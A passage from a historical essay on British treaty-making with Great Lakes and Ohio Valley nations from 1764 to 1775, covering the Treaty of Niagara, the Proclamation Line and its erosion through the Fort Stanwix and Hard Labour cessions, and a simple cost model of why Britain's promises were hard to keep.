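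*Anishinaabe Treaty-Making in the 18th- and 19th-Century Northern Great Lakes* (Corbiere, 2019) quotes the letter in which Johnson proposed terms to Gage that February. (Anishinaabe is the name that Ojibwes, Odawas, Potawatomis and their relatives use for themselves.) Johnson wanted to promise open trade at the main posts, no settlement without the nations' permission, justice against colonists who robbed or killed Native people, and help against enemies. He also wanted to record the agreement in the Native way, with a large belt that people would bring out at later meetings as a reminder.

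### Peace with the Senecas

The Senecas came to terms first. They lived closer to British settlements than the nations of the lakes did, and most of the other Six Nations had stayed out of the war. On 3 April 1764, at Johnson's house in the Mohawk Valley, their deputies accepted nine articles, which The London Gazette printed in June. The Senecas agreed to stop fighting, return captives and deserters, and treat the Delawares and Shawnees as enemies. They also ceded a tract about fourteen miles long and four miles wide that included the Niagara portage.

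Under the remaining articles printed in The London Gazette, the Senecas left three chiefs as hostages and agreed to hand over any Seneca who murdered or robbed a British subject, for trial under English law. Johnson promised that colonists who committed such crimes against Senecas would face trial too. He also promised the Senecas a full pardon, fair trade, a return to the Covenant Chain, and "quiet and peaceable Possession" of their other rights.

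The Senecas ceded the tract on the condition that the king keep it for his own use and that some Senecas be present when surveyors marked its boundaries. Amherst had let officers settle near Fort Niagara, so the Senecas had reason to fear that land ceded for a road would become farms.

### The Niagara council

Over the winter, Algonquin and Nipissing messengers invited other nations to a council at Niagara. They carried strings of wampum and printed copies of the Royal Proclamation of the previous October, in which the king had reserved the country west of the mountains for Native nations.

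About 2,000 people from some 24 nations came in July, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Niagara, 1764*. Borrows calls them 2,000 chiefs, but Johnson's *Letter to Cadwallader Colden*, written on 23 August to New York's acting governor, gives a total of "upwards of 2000" that includes everyone from the Six Nations who had travelled with him. An incomplete count that Corbiere reprints comes to 1,725, including 150 women and children. Of the 1,575 men, only 386 were Odawas, Ojibwes, Menominees, Wyandots, Foxes or Sauks. The count omits Crees, Nipissings and others whom Johnson met, so the western share was larger, but the Six Nations and the Mohawk villages of Canada probably still made up most of the gathering.

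Many of those who had fought Britain hardest stayed away from the Niagara council. Johnson reported that Pontiac was on the Maumee River with about 300 followers, that the Potawatomis did not trust the British enough to come, and that the Shawnees and Delawares were watching from the Scioto. The Genesee Senecas and the Wyandots of Detroit had also fought Britain, but they came. The historian Jon Parmenter, cited by Corbiere, therefore goes too far when he says the council failed for Johnson because none of the chiefs and warriors who had fought Britain attended. Still, Johnson could not end the war at Niagara while the Ohio nations and Pontiac's followers were absent.

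Johnson used his control of trade, which the war had stopped, to put pressure on those who did come. On 28 July, according to the summary in GRASAC's *Niagara Congress Minutes, July 28, 1764*, a catalogue record from a research network on the Great Lakes, he stressed that the English were the only people left to trade with. The Odawas of Michilimackinac had protected the survivors of the garrison there and escorted them to Montreal. On 19 July they told Johnson that their families were in distress, and they proposed prices that counted one buckskin or two doeskins as a beaver. He allowed them two days of trade. After that, he said, they would have to wait until Britain had subdued its enemies, whom he blamed for the Odawas' poverty. He would not let them buy ammunition, the first thing Amherst had restricted.

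Britain was also in a weak position. Colonel Bradstreet, at Niagara with the army he was about to take along Lake Erie, told Johnson that he might be able to set up a post, but that the Indians would decide whether Britain kept it. Johnson agreed and wished people had understood this earlier. The war had convinced the British that the nations could do more harm than previously thought, while the halt in trade had made it harder for the nations to keep fighting.

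Johnson first tried to make a separate agreement with each nation, but according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, the chiefs conferred in his absence and presented a united front. The terms still varied a good deal.

| Nations | What they undertook | What Johnson promised |
|---|---|---|
| Senecas | To return captives and cede land along the Niagara River | Pardon, trade, secure possession of their other rights and a place in the Covenant Chain |
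| Wyandots of Detroit | To keep the peace; they also gave up three prisoners, all they had | Their original rights and privileges, and trade |
| Odawas, Ojibwes, Menominees and other western nations | To accept a new garrison at Michilimackinac, protect it, and help recover captives and the traders' losses | A place in the Covenant Chain, regulated trade, a hearing for complaints and presents |

The Wyandots, whom the British called Hurons, made peace in writing. The summary in GRASAC's *Treaty with the Hurons, July 17, 1764* includes the promise about their rights, while Niagara-on-the-Lake Museum's *Article of Peace from the 1764 Treaty of Niagara (copy)* gives the date as 18 July. The western nations as a whole signed no single document, which may be why accounts of their terms differ. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, Britain promised to compensate the traders, but Johnson leaves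 that to the nations in both his speech and his letter.

The Senecas gave up the most for peace. They arrived late, because of rumours that the British planned treachery, and brought fourteen prisoners. They then ceded land four miles deep on both sides of the river from Lake Ontario to Lake Erie, more than twice what their deputies had agreed to in April. Johnson wrote that they also insisted on giving him the islands, to make up for the delay. The cession is poor evidence that Native nations accepted the Proclamation's rules for buying land, although The Canadian Encyclopedia treats it as a sign that they did. The Senecas gave up the land to obtain a pardon while a British army camped beside them.

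### Belts and presents

The parties exchanged about 84 belts. On 31 July Johnson crossed the river to the western nations' camp and presented the largest, 23 rows wide, with the date 1764 and two figures holding hands. He asked them to fix one end at Sault Ste Marie while the other stayed at his house. An Ojibwe chief replied that Michilimackinac was more central, and the Odawas there became the belt's keepers.

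Johnson also gave the chiefs medals in exchange for their French ones. Gage had ordered a new design for him, showing an Englishman and an Indian in friendly conversation. Unlike Amherst's medals, the large ones at Niagara went to chiefs as representatives of their nations.

Some presents were meant to win goodwill rather than to prevent another war. Johnson gave one to people from the north-west side of Lake Superior, who had taken no part in the fighting and whom he thought too remote to give much trouble. He wanted nations that traded at British posts to think well of the English. In the bargaining example, this goodwill is part of the 30 that an alliance was worth to Britain without France.

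The total cost of the presents is hard to establish because a fire in 1911 destroyed many of Johnson's papers. The losses were especially severe for 1763 to 1765, the years when the department's spending would be most revealing, according to the preface to *The Papers of Sir William Johnson* (University of the State of New York, 1925). The great belt alone was worth more than £30, according to Johnson's minutes.

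It is also uncertain whether Johnson promised presents every year. In the minutes that Corbiere quotes, Johnson offered the Odawas a present and some rum as proof of the king's bounty, which sounds like a single gift. But Odawa and Ojibwe tradition describes a lasting obligation. Corbiere interprets a belt showing a ship at one end and 24 people holding a rope tied to it as a British promise to deliver goods to those people's nations forever. A clergyman sketched this belt in 1852, when an Odawa leader had it. An Ojibwe family from Garden River, near Sault Ste Marie, also passed down a story that England had promised presents every year until the end of time, and had given their ancestor a round medal because a circle has no end.

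Such traditions can merge several events, and the Garden River story may describe a later renewal of the alliance. But Johnson's secretary often left out what a belt looked like or who was speaking, so an omission from his records proves little. British officials also gave out presents at Michilimackinac until the post moved to Mackinac Island in 1781, which fits the tradition.

### The Proclamation as a treaty

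The king issued the Royal Proclamation without the agreement of any Native nation, and lawyers have often treated it as his act alone, which would mean the Crown could change it without asking anyone. Borrows argues that the Proclamation became part of a treaty at Niagara, because Johnson presented it there and the nations accepted it. The speeches, belts and presents made up the rest of the treaty. In his view, these guaranteed that the nations would govern themselves, so the Proclamation's claims to British sovereignty over their land did not bind them. Canada does not officially recognise the treaty.

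Borrows says that Johnson read the Proclamation's terms aloud, but the records suggest that he paraphrased them. The summary in GRASAC's *Niagara Congress Minutes, July 17, 1764* describes him explaining its contents in diplomatic language, without naming the document. Corbiere's earlier article in Canada Watch, *Parchment, wampum, letters, and symbols* (2013), similarly says that Johnson did not translate the text directly and spoke in metaphors, such as a fire that would never go out and a ship that would always be full of goods. Johnson did clearly tell the nations at Niagara that the king recognised their ownership of the land. Corbiere thinks the Proclamation itself was written for settlers and officials, as a legal basis for taking that land later.

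Some of those present knew more about the Proclamation than Johnson told them in July, because the messengers had carried copies and he had explained its clauses to the Six Nations in December. But most of the western delegates probably agreed to Johnson's account of it. That supports Borrows's argument about sovereignty, since nobody can have consented to a claim that Johnson left out, but it weakens Borrows's argument that the Proclamation's text became a treaty.

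Johnson's letters support Borrows on sovereignty. Within a year of the council, he read another British treaty in which people who had made peace with him at Niagara appeared to accept subjection. He blamed a mistake or an ignorant interpreter. He wrote that these people had no word that conveyed "the most distant idea of subjection", and that explaining it to them properly might do "infinite harm". Johnson disliked having rivals in Indian diplomacy, so he had some reason to find fault with the treaty. But he also represented the Crown, and admitting that its new allies had never agreed to be its subjects did not obviously help him.

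The Seneca articles are harder to reconcile with Borrows's account. He describes an agreement that neither side would interfere in the other's internal affairs, and says Native leaders expressed it with a two-row belt, whose parallel lines stand for two boats travelling side by side. Corbiere surveyed the minutes and found descriptions of very few belts, none of which matches that one. By April the Senecas had accepted English trials for some crimes and given up the right to seek redress in their own way. The articles covered only offences between Senecas and British subjects, so the Senecas still governed themselves at home, but they had less freedom than the belt implies.

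Later Native recollections support Borrows's interpretation. In 1818 an Anishinaabe speaker at Drummond Island, in Lake Huron, held up the belt of 1764 and recalled Johnson promising that their families would never be in want. In the 1840s the Algonquins and Nipissings showed officials a copy of the Proclamation to defend their hunting grounds on the Ottawa River, and according to a colonial report, Native people regarded it as a charter. Taken together, the evidence shows that Niagara was a treaty of alliance that included a promise about land. Native nations could reasonably hold Britain to that promise, even if few of them had heard the Proclamation word for word.

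### The Board of Trade's plan of 1764

On 10 July, while Johnson was in council at Niagara, the Board of Trade completed its Plan for the Future Management of Indian Affairs. Johnson's promises depended on whoever held power in London and at the posts, and the plan would have created a permanent administration to carry out those promises.

The plan divided the colonies into a northern and a southern district, each under a superintendent. Army commanders and governors would now need the superintendent's consent to hold general councils with Native nations, so a commander could not override a superintendent as Amherst had overridden Johnson. In the north, traders would need licences and could do business only at the posts. A commissary at each post, assisted by an interpreter and a smith, would supervise the traders and help to fix prices. Traders could not sell rum or give a hunter more than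 50 shillings' credit.

These rules addressed many of the complaints Native leaders had made before the war, including high prices and dishonest traders. The smiths would mend guns and tools, as the French had done. But the Board expected the system to cost about £20,000 a year and wanted to pay for it with a tax on the trade. Parliament never passed the tax or the plan. Johnson carried out parts of the plan anyway, and by 1767 he had commissaries at several posts.

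British policy on the west also changed with each ministry, and none lasted long enough to make the plan work. *The New Regime, 1765-1767* (Alvord and Carter, 1916) describes three approaches in as many years. George Grenville's government, which produced the plan, favoured orderly settlement under imperial control. Lord Rockingham's tended towards closing the country beyond the mountains, and Lord Chatham's wanted settlers to move west quickly.

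### Croghan's mission and Pontiac's peace

Croghan set out from Fort Pitt in May 1765 to arrange the British occupation of the Illinois country. On 8 June Kickapoos and Mascoutens attacked his party near the mouth of the Wabash, killed several men, including three Shawnees, and took him prisoner. The attack eventually helped him, because his captors feared a war with the Shawnees and wanted someone to make peace for them. They released him, and he met Pontiac in July and then held councils at Detroit.

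Croghan reported that the western nations would let the British take over the French posts. But they insisted that the French had lived there by permission and had always rewarded them for it, and that the British would also have to make proper returns if they wanted to keep the posts.

The army soon found that it needed presents too. Captain Thomas Stirling took over Fort de Chartres that October with a small force. Alvord and Carter explain that he and Gage expected Croghan to be waiting there with supplies. Croghan was not there, and Stirling spent almost two months short of food, ammunition and presents for his Native neighbours.

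Johnson made peace with Pontiac at Oswego, on Lake Ontario, in July 1766. Odawa, Potawatomi, Wyandot and Ojibwe chiefs also took part. Pontiac accepted the alliance and the British posts but gave up no land, prisoners or hostages. He thanked Johnson for sending plenty of goods to Detroit, which would let his people clothe their children.

Pontiac called Johnson "Father". At Detroit in 1761, Odawa and Wyandot leaders had addressed the British as "Brother", a term for equals, who had no special duty to provide for each other. In 1765 Johnson's emissary Marsac had taken belts around the upper lakes to make the British king father to the nations there. By accepting the title, Britain took on the duties Onontio had once performed.

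Many historians call the outcome a stalemate, because the nations could not drive out the British, who in turn could not conquer them. Each side could still do serious harm, but neither could expect to gain much by fighting on. The settlement around the lakes fits this description well. Britain got its posts back, and the nations there kept their land and recovered trade and presents. Kitchie-Negou, an Ojibwe chief who had killed at least five British captives at Michilimackinac, never stood trial, and in 1781 he signed a treaty with the British there.

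The description fits less well farther east. The Senecas had lost land, and the Delawares and Shawnees had surrendered captives and hostages to Bouquet's army. These nations lived within reach of British troops, while an expedition to the Illinois country would have cost Britain far more than a few boatloads of presents. Distance also helps explain why Pontiac, who had led the siege of Detroit, received better terms than the Senecas.

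### Complaints about cost and the decision of 1768

Once the danger had passed, officials began to complain about the cost of diplomacy. In March 1766 Parliament had repealed the Stamp Act, its main attempt to make the colonists pay for the army in America, so British taxpayers paid for the commissaries and most of the presents. Gage had supported Johnson's diplomacy during the war, but now he questioned the bills, especially those from the Illinois country. French traders who had moved across the Mississippi were still competing for furs there, and Croghan and Edward Cole, the commissary, gave presents freely.

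Merchants in Canada objected to the trade rules, which confined trade to the posts. French traders had long spent the winter in distant villages, where hunters could get supplies on credit and hand over their furs on the spot. Trade at the posts was easier to supervise, which protected Native people from fraud, but some hunters had to travel hundreds of miles to get goods. Many Native people wanted traders to come to them.

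In March 1768 the Board of Trade recommended returning regulation of trade to the colonies, and Lord Hillsborough, the colonial secretary, told the governors of the change in April. The colonies would also have to pay for any officials they appointed. The superintendents kept charge of diplomacy, presents and boundaries, each with a budget of a few thousand pounds a year. Johnson had to withdraw his commissaries from the posts.

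The colonies did little to replace them. A trader might buy his goods in New York, carry them through Canada and sell them near Detroit, so one colony's rules were useless without the others'. New York proposed a joint meeting, but the colonies never agreed on a common system, and more rum reached the villages. In 1774 Parliament put the western lakes and the Ohio country under the government of Quebec, partly so one authority could regulate the trade. War broke out between Britain and the colonies before the new system could take effect.

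Trade regulation lapsed sooner than presents and councils did. In 1768 the Ojibwes could still alarm the British at Michilimackinac. When the army arrested the post's commander, Major Robert Rogers, who had been generous with presents, Minavavana and two other Ojibwe chiefs threw their English flags into the lake and invited the Odawas to a feast. Rumours of another war spread. British officials settled the chiefs' grievances, and the chiefs eventually rejoined the alliance.

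That September Johnson took twenty boatloads of goods to a council at Fort Stanwix, in New York. The present was far larger than any he could give on his ordinary budget, but it was payment for a vast cession of land. The government was more willing to spend heavily on buying territory than on supervising the people who traded there.

Johnson died in July 1774, and his nephew Guy Johnson succeeded him as superintendent. He met the Six Nations for a week that December and again in January. By July 1775, when Britain needed Native allies against its colonists, he was holding a council at Oswego.

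## The Proclamation Line and its erosion

George III issued the Royal Proclamation of 7 October 1763, which Johnson paraphrased at Niagara, mainly to set up governments for Quebec, East Florida, West Florida and Grenada, territories he had gained in the Treaty of Paris. His orders about Native land and trade came at the end.

### The king's orders

In the *Royal Proclamation of 1763*, George III forbade the governors of the older colonies to grant land beyond the sources of the rivers that flow into the Atlantic, which put the boundary along the crest of the Appalachians. He reserved the country west of it for the Indians' use, except for the new colonies and the Hudson's Bay Company's territory. Governors also could not grant land farther east that Native nations had never ceded or sold. Officials could announce a watershed boundary without surveying it first, but it did not match where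 people lived, since some colonists were already west of it and some Native people were east.

The king forbade his subjects to buy, settle or occupy the reserved land without his licence, but the only penalty he set was his "Displeasure". He also ordered anyone already there to leave.

A separate rule covered Native land inside the colonies, where private buyers had committed what the king called "great Frauds and Abuses". Now only the Crown, or the proprietors in colonies such as Pennsylvania, could buy it, and only at a public meeting of the Indians called by the governor. Speculators could no longer lawfully buy a tract from a few men who had no right to sell it. But a nation that wanted to sell now had only one lawful buyer, so it could not use rival offers to raise the price.

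Any British subject could trade with Native people if he took out a free licence from his governor and left a security, which he would lose if he broke the regulations. Officers of the army and the Indian Department had orders to arrest criminal suspects who fled into the reserve, which had no court, and send them for trial to the colony where the crime had occurred.

The king also limited his promise. He barred land grants "for the present, and until our further Pleasure be known", so he could move the line or abolish it. He reserved the land "under our Sovereignty, Protection, and Dominion", although the nations around the lakes had never ceded it to him. In the same document he offered free land to veterans of the war, from 50 acres for a private to 5,000 for a field officer, which gave many more people a reason to want the west open.

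### Origins before Pontiac's War

Rhoades's *Blood and Boundaries* traces the policy behind the Proclamation to before Pontiac's War, though people often credit the war with winning the Proclamation. Colonel Bouquet's 1761 ban on trespassers described the country west of the Alleghenies as the Indians' hunting ground. In May 1763 Lord Egremont, the minister responsible for the colonies, asked the Board of Trade to plan a Native territory in the west, before he could have heard about that month's attack on Detroit. The Board replied that the west should stay closed to settlers, at least for the time being.

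When news of the war reached London, the Board urged the king to issue a proclamation at once, to show the nations that he was determined to stop land grants and settlement. The war therefore explains the proclamation's timing and probably its roughness. Rhoades calls it an ad hoc measure. George III had wanted to put the reserve under Quebec's courts so that crimes committed there could be tried. The Board objected that Quebec's governor would favour French Canadian traders. It also preferred to base Britain's claim to the west on the British alliance with the Six Nations rather than on conquest from France. The ministers dropped the king's idea, and the reserve had no civil government.

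So fear of such a war may have produced the policy, though the war itself did not. Egremont thought that preventing "Indian Disturbances" mattered even more than guarding the colonies against foreign powers. In the bargaining example's terms, he put the harm *H* much higher than Amherst did. He also made his request after France had given up Canada, which suggests that the nations could win a promise from Britain through their own strength, without a French rival, though Britain would find that promise much harder to keep than to announce.

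### Settlers at Redstone Creek

Colonists, most of them Virginians, had begun to settle around Redstone Creek, on the Monongahela River south of Fort Pitt, before the king forbade it. In 1761 Bouquet ordered Angus McDonald, a sergeant at a small post nearby, to clear them out. McDonald spent the summer looking for them and seized some of their horses, but he could not catch the men, who kept well away from his fort. The Indians told him that white hunters were killing all their deer.

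The same thing happened on a larger scale after Pontiac's War. In the summer and autumn of 1765 soldiers from Fort Pitt drove the settlers out, but the settlers returned when the soldiers went back to the fort. They staked what they called tomahawk claims by chopping marks into trees around the land they wanted. Francis Fauquier, Virginia's lieutenant governor, issued a proclamation against them in April 1766 and admitted to the Board of Trade that he did not know how to stop them.

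That June General Gage sent Captain James Mackay to Redstone with a party of Shawnee and Delaware chiefs, who could see that the army was trying to remove the settlers. Mackay warned the settlers that if they stayed, the Indians would be encouraged to take justice into their own hands, and the settlers would have only themselves to blame. The settlers ignored this warning, which meant in effect that the Crown would not protect them and might leave the Shawnees and Delawares to enforce the line.

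Gage offered Fauquier troops several times, but Fauquier refused to use soldiers against civilians, even after Lord Shelburne, by then the minister responsible, threatened to recall him. By early 1768 Johnson estimated that more than 500 families were living at Redstone Creek. Governor Sharpe of Maryland wrote in a letter, held in the Maryland State Archives, that Pennsylvania's governor and the commander at Pittsburgh had both ordered the settlers off, and that the settlers had answered that they "were determined to remain there". In February 1768 Pennsylvania's assembly made it a capital crime to stay on land that the colony had not bought from the Indians, but nobody was hanged for it.

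The settlers had good reason to stay. According to *Friends and Enemies in Penn's Woods*, some farmers in Pennsylvania expected the government to buy the land eventually and hoped their houses and fields would strengthen their claims when it did. Rhoades suggests that the Proclamation may even have encouraged them. It stopped wealthy speculators from getting legal title to western land, so poor families willing to break the law had less competition for it.

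### Washington and the land companies

Speculators still pursued land beyond the line. George Washington had been trying to get land near the forks of the Ohio since the 1750s, for himself and for the men of his Virginia regiment, but Fauquier had turned him down because the request conflicted with British policy towards the Indians. In the *Letter from George Washington to William Crawford* of 17 September 1767, Washington asked Crawford, who lived beyond the mountains, to look for good land on the forbidden side of the line. Crawford would find and mark the tracts, Washington would pay for the surveys and patents, and they would share the land.

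Washington told Crawford, "between ourselves", that he saw the Proclamation only as "a temporary expedient to quiet the Minds of the Indians". He expected it to fall within a few years, especially once the Indians consented to settlement, and thought that anyone who waited until then would be too late to claim good land. He advised Crawford to pretend to be hunting game while he looked for land. Washington feared censure for his opinion of the king's order, and he also worried that other speculators would copy the scheme if they heard about it.

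His view of the Proclamation was close to the Board of Trade's. The Board had always expected to replace the mountain line with a negotiated one, and in its 1764 plan it told the superintendents to find out where the nations wanted the boundary. The Board meant the mountain line as a delay, but the delay gave speculators and squatters time to claim the best land before anyone had bought it.

Washington had to hide his plans, but larger investors could lobby openly. Virginia's Greenbrier and Loyal companies held claims that the line cut off. The Indiana Company, a group of Pennsylvania traders and their backers, wanted land on the Ohio to make up for wartime losses. George Croghan was a member, and Johnson was a silent partner. The Crown relied on the Indian Department to hold the line, but Croghan and Johnson, who ran most of the department's western diplomacy, stood to profit from moving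 it.

### Crimes without punishment

Settlers also killed Native people, and the colonies rarely punished the killers. Johnson had promised the Senecas in 1764 that colonists who committed such crimes would stand trial. But under the Proclamation a suspect went back to his own colony, where his neighbours sat on the jury. Gage and Johnson both complained that frontier juries would not convict a colonist of killing an Indian.

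Some suspects never stood trial. In January 1768 Frederick Stump and his servant murdered ten Native people in Pennsylvania, a crime that Sharpe feared would start a war. Magistrates jailed both men at Carlisle, but an armed crowd freed them. In Virginia, John Ryan, already suspected of murdering a Delaware chief, helped kill two more Indians near the Greenbrier River in 1769. Lord Botetourt, the new governor, offered a reward for information leading to his arrest. A sheriff suggested that presents might calm the Ohio nations, but Botetourt disapproved of giving any.

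New Jersey, by contrast, had executed the murderers of some Indians, and in 1768 the Six Nations gave its governor, William Franklin, a name meaning "Doer of Justice" for this reason. New Jersey was far from Redstone, and its jurors had less to fear from their neighbours if they convicted. Johnson saw that the failures elsewhere were weakening his own position. He wrote that he could no longer put the Indians off with promises of justice, since they saw plainly that the British "either want the Power or the will to redress them".

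In April 1768 the government gave up much of the power it had when Lord Hillsborough ordered Gage to abandon every western post except Michilimackinac, Detroit and Fort Pitt. Hillsborough told Gage that the Proclamation had been a temporary measure and had served its purpose, and that the colonies could now police the frontier themselves. Rhoades reads this as an admission of failure. The government also wanted to save money, and by then it was more concerned about unrest in towns such as Boston than about killings on the Monongahela.

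### The Treaty of Hard Labour

That same spring, the Board of Trade decided to move the boundary west. It wanted a line from Fort Stanwix, in New York, to the Ohio River, down the Ohio to the mouth of the Kanawha, and then south behind Virginia and the Carolinas. *Treaty of Hard Labor* (Anderson, 2024) describes the government as having "relented". Officials hoped that Native nations would respect a boundary they had agreed to, and that a line beyond the existing settlements would be easier to defend.

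John Stuart, Johnson's counterpart in the south, arranged the southern part of the line with the Cherokees at Hard Labour, South Carolina, in October 1768. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *The Treaty of Hard Labor*, the Virginia section ran straight from a mine on the upper Kanawha to the river's mouth. The Cherokees gave up their claims east of it, which covered most of what is now West Virginia. The treaty names no price for the land and mentions only the king's "generosity & paternal Goodness". In return, Stuart promised that no colonist would settle beyond the line on any pretence, and that nobody would alter it without the Cherokees' consent at a general meeting.

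### The Treaty of Fort Stanwix

Johnson was supposed to arrange the northern part to match. The minutes of his council at Fort Stanwix, which the University of Nebraska–Lincoln reprints in *Treaty of Fort Stanwix*, record that 2,200 Native people had arrived by 22 October 1768, with more on the way. Most belonged to the Six Nations. The chiefs also included one Shawnee, Benevissica, and two Delawares, Killbuck and Turtleheart. Turtleheart was probably the man to whom British officers had given smallpox blankets in 1763.

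The Six Nations' speaker began by saying that a line would help both sides if the colonists kept to it. But daily experience, he said, had taught his people that whites would "forget their agreements for the sake of our Lands". Johnson used the same fear to argue for a bigger sale. Colonists would soon break a line that ran too close to the settlements, he said, whereas a generous cession would give them room and give the colonies time to pass laws.

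The Six Nations protected their own country as well as they could. They refused to sell the land around their towns between the Susquehanna and Lake Ontario, telling Johnson that nobody could expect them to give up what lay "at our Doors". The hardest bargaining was with the Oneidas over the portage near the fort, where they planned to earn money by carrying traders' goods. A New England missionary had been urging them not to sell. Johnson met their chiefs privately at night and offered 500 dollars, plus presents for each chief, if they would move the line west. They settled for 600 dollars and equal use of the portage, on top of the fees Johnson had already paid privately.

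The Six Nations offered Johnson more land to the south-west than he had orders to buy. They claimed the country south of the Ohio as far as the Cherokee River, now the Tennessee, because their warriors had once conquered it. The king had told Johnson to stop at the Kanawha to avoid a dispute with the southern nations, but Johnson accepted the offer. The extra cession followed the Ohio for more than 600 miles and included most of Kentucky.

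The Six Nations did not live on this land. Shawnees, Delawares, Mingos and Cherokees hunted there, and for the Shawnees it was one of their main sources of meat and skins. *Fort Stanwix, Treaty of*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the Six Nations' claim "specious". That may be too strong, since their warriors had fought over the region and British officials had often accepted their word on it. But their claim rested on old victories, so they gave up little by selling it. World History Commons' *Excerpts from the Treaty of Fort Stanwix* points out that they also kept their standing with Britain, to the detriment of the nations they spoke for. The cession included land beyond the Alleghenies that Pennsylvania had returned to the Six Nations at Easton ten years before, when the British needed the Ohio nations to stay out of the fighting.

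On 5 November one chief from each of the Six Nations signed the deed. It also listed the Shawnees, Delawares and Mingos as sellers, but none of them signed. The Crown paid £10,460 7s. 3d. in money and goods, and Pennsylvania's proprietors owed another 10,000 dollars for the land inside their colony. The chiefs told the king that the payment for the land "must be far short of its value". They sold it on condition that their warriors could still hunt there. They also signed a separate grant for the traders of the Indiana Company.

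The council followed the Proclamation's rule on purchases almost exactly. The Crown bought the land at a public assembly, before witnesses from several colonies. But the king had not said how to decide who owned the land, so Johnson could choose the seller. He chose the allies through whom Britain claimed the west, and they were also the people least affected by losing Kentucky.

Historians have suggested several motives for the larger cession. The National Park Service's *1768 Boundary Line Treaty of Fort Stanwix* mentions Johnson's private interests, his worry about French agents on the Mississippi, and a wish to keep the western nations from uniting again. The minutes lend some support to the last two. On 29 October chiefs told Johnson that the Shawnees had sent belts calling the nations to a meeting near the mouth of the Ohio. According to the message, the Spanish and French had been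 promising help against the English. Johnson told the Shawnees and Delawares not to believe stories about French fleets, and no fleet came. If he hoped to divide the nations, the sale also worked against that aim by giving the Shawnees a new reason to look for allies.

The Board of Trade told Johnson to move the line back to the Kanawha, but he refused, and the cession stood. The cession also undercut the line that Stuart had just promised the Cherokees. They had kept their right to refuse another change for just two years when they gave up more land at Lochaber, South Carolina, in October 1770. The West Virginia Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Lochaber* attributes this to settlers' demands, which the first cession had not satisfied.

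| Date | Who set the line | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| October 1763 | The king alone | Along the crest of the Appalachians |
| October 1768, Hard Labour | Stuart and the Cherokees | Behind the Carolinas, then from the upper Kanawha to its mouth |
| November 1768, Fort Stanwix | Johnson and the Six Nations | From central New York to the Ohio above Fort Pitt, then down the Ohio to the mouth of the Tennessee |
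| October 1770, Lochaber | Stuart and the Cherokees | West as far as the Kentucky River |

### Fort Pitt and Dunmore's War

The Ohio nations tried to respond to the sale together. In 1770 the Shawnees held a large council on the Scioto River, and Cherokees who feared for their hunting grounds in Kentucky joined them. The commander at Fort Pitt reported belts passing constantly from one nation to another. Gage admitted that Johnson's land dealing and the Virginians' behaviour had caused the trouble, and he knew that the Ohio nations had stored enough ammunition for a serious war. Johnson asked Guyasuta, who had helped start the war of 1763, to talk them out of fighting. Guyasuta succeeded, but nobody addressed the grievances that had led them to meet.

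In the autumn of 1772 Gage withdrew the garrison from Fort Pitt to save money and free troops for the coast. The soldiers had never kept settlers out, but Native people could at least complain to them. Pennsylvania and Virginia both claimed the area, and early in 1774 an agent of Lord Dunmore, Virginia's governor, took over the fort and renamed it after him. Dunmore thought trying to hold settlers back was useless. In a report quoted in the documentary collection *Dunmore's War*, he told London that they "acquire no attachment to Place".

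That spring colonists came down the Ohio to explore, clear farms and mark out claims. RootsWeb's *Dunmore's War*, a local history, describes several clashes between them and Native people along the river. One of the colonists was Michael Cresap, who kept a store at Redstone and had taken up large tracts with Virginia's approval. At the end of April a group of colonists murdered a party of Mingos near Yellow Creek, including relatives of a leader named Logan, who killed settlers in revenge. Captain Mackay had warned the people at Redstone eight years earlier that Native people might get justice for themselves in this way. Dunmore treated Logan's killings as a reason for war and called out the militia.

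The Shawnees fought with few allies, since the Six Nations and most of the western nations stayed out. On 10 October 1774 they and some Mingos attacked part of Dunmore's army at Point Pleasant, at the mouth of the Kanawha. Andrew Lewis commanded this force. He headed the Greenbrier Company and had represented Virginia in the Fort Stanwix negotiations. The Shawnees withdrew after a day of heavy losses on both sides. Later that month, at Camp Charlotte, their leaders accepted the Ohio as the boundary and gave up hunting south of it, a right the Six Nations had made a condition of the sale.

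Dunmore, a royal governor, had used his office to promote settlement. The ban on private purchases was hardly more effective. In March 1775 Richard Henderson, a North Carolina speculator, bought a huge tract in Kentucky and Tennessee from Cherokee leaders. Dunmore and North Carolina's governor both denounced the deal, but settlers moved in anyway.

### The Quebec Act

While Virginia was preparing for war, Parliament returned to the idea behind George III's 1763 proclamation. The boundary clause in PrimaryDocuments.ca's *Quebec Act, 1774 (UK)* extended Quebec south to the Ohio and west to the Mississippi. The Act's main purpose was to give the French-speaking colony a permanent government, but Rhoades argues that ministers also wanted to keep Virginians out of the country north of the Ohio. He has good evidence from Parliament, where Alexander Wedderburn, the solicitor general, said openly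 that the new border was meant to stop settlement. William Knox, a colonial official, explained that settlers had ignored earlier bans because no civil court could reach them. The Act brought them under Quebec's criminal courts, at least on paper.

Rhoades also thinks that the government hoped to deter settlers by keeping French property law, tolerating Catholicism and providing no elected assembly. This is harder to establish, because the presence of French-speaking inhabitants was reason enough to keep their property law and tolerate their religion. Canada's History's *Tolerance or Tyranny?* (2024) describes the Quebec Act as a formal recognition of Indigenous lands. The boundary clause is weak support for that description, since it names rivers and colonies but no Native nation, and it annexed the country only "during his Majesty's Pleasure".

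Whatever its exact purpose, the act did not protect the Shawnees' hunting grounds in Kentucky, which lay south of the Ohio River, outside the area it covered. Colonists still hated it, and Richard Henry Lee of Virginia, an heir to one of the old land companies, called it the worst of their grievances. The American Revolution began within a year, before Britain could see whether the courts would work. In 1783 Britain gave the land on both sides of the Ohio to the United States.

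### Why the promise was hard to keep

The king could deliver presents through his own officers, but to keep his promise about land he had to control his subjects. They had votes in colonial assemblies, seats on juries, and the sympathy of governors who wanted land themselves. Stopping them would have taken far more troops than Gage had, and probably courts and sheriffs beyond the mountains. In 1771 William Nelson, Virginia's acting governor, asked how any law could prevent abuses a hundred miles from the nearest magistrate.

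The bargaining example can be extended to cover this. Let *E* be the yearly cost to Britain of keeping settlers out. If it fails to do so, let *p* be the chance that the injured nation goes to war, doing harm *H*, and *q* the chance that it goes over to France, which costs Britain the denial value *D*. Keeping the promise pays when

*pH* + *qD* > *E*.

Suppose that *H* = 60 and *D* = 70, as before, that *E* = 40, and that *p* and *q* are both one half. With France nearby, Britain loses an average of 30 + 35 = 65 by breaking the promise, so it does better to spend the 40 to keep it. Without France, the second term disappears and the average loss falls to 30, so Britain does better to let the settlers in. If British diplomats also persuade the nation's neighbours to stay out of any war, *p* might fall to a quarter, and the average loss to 15.

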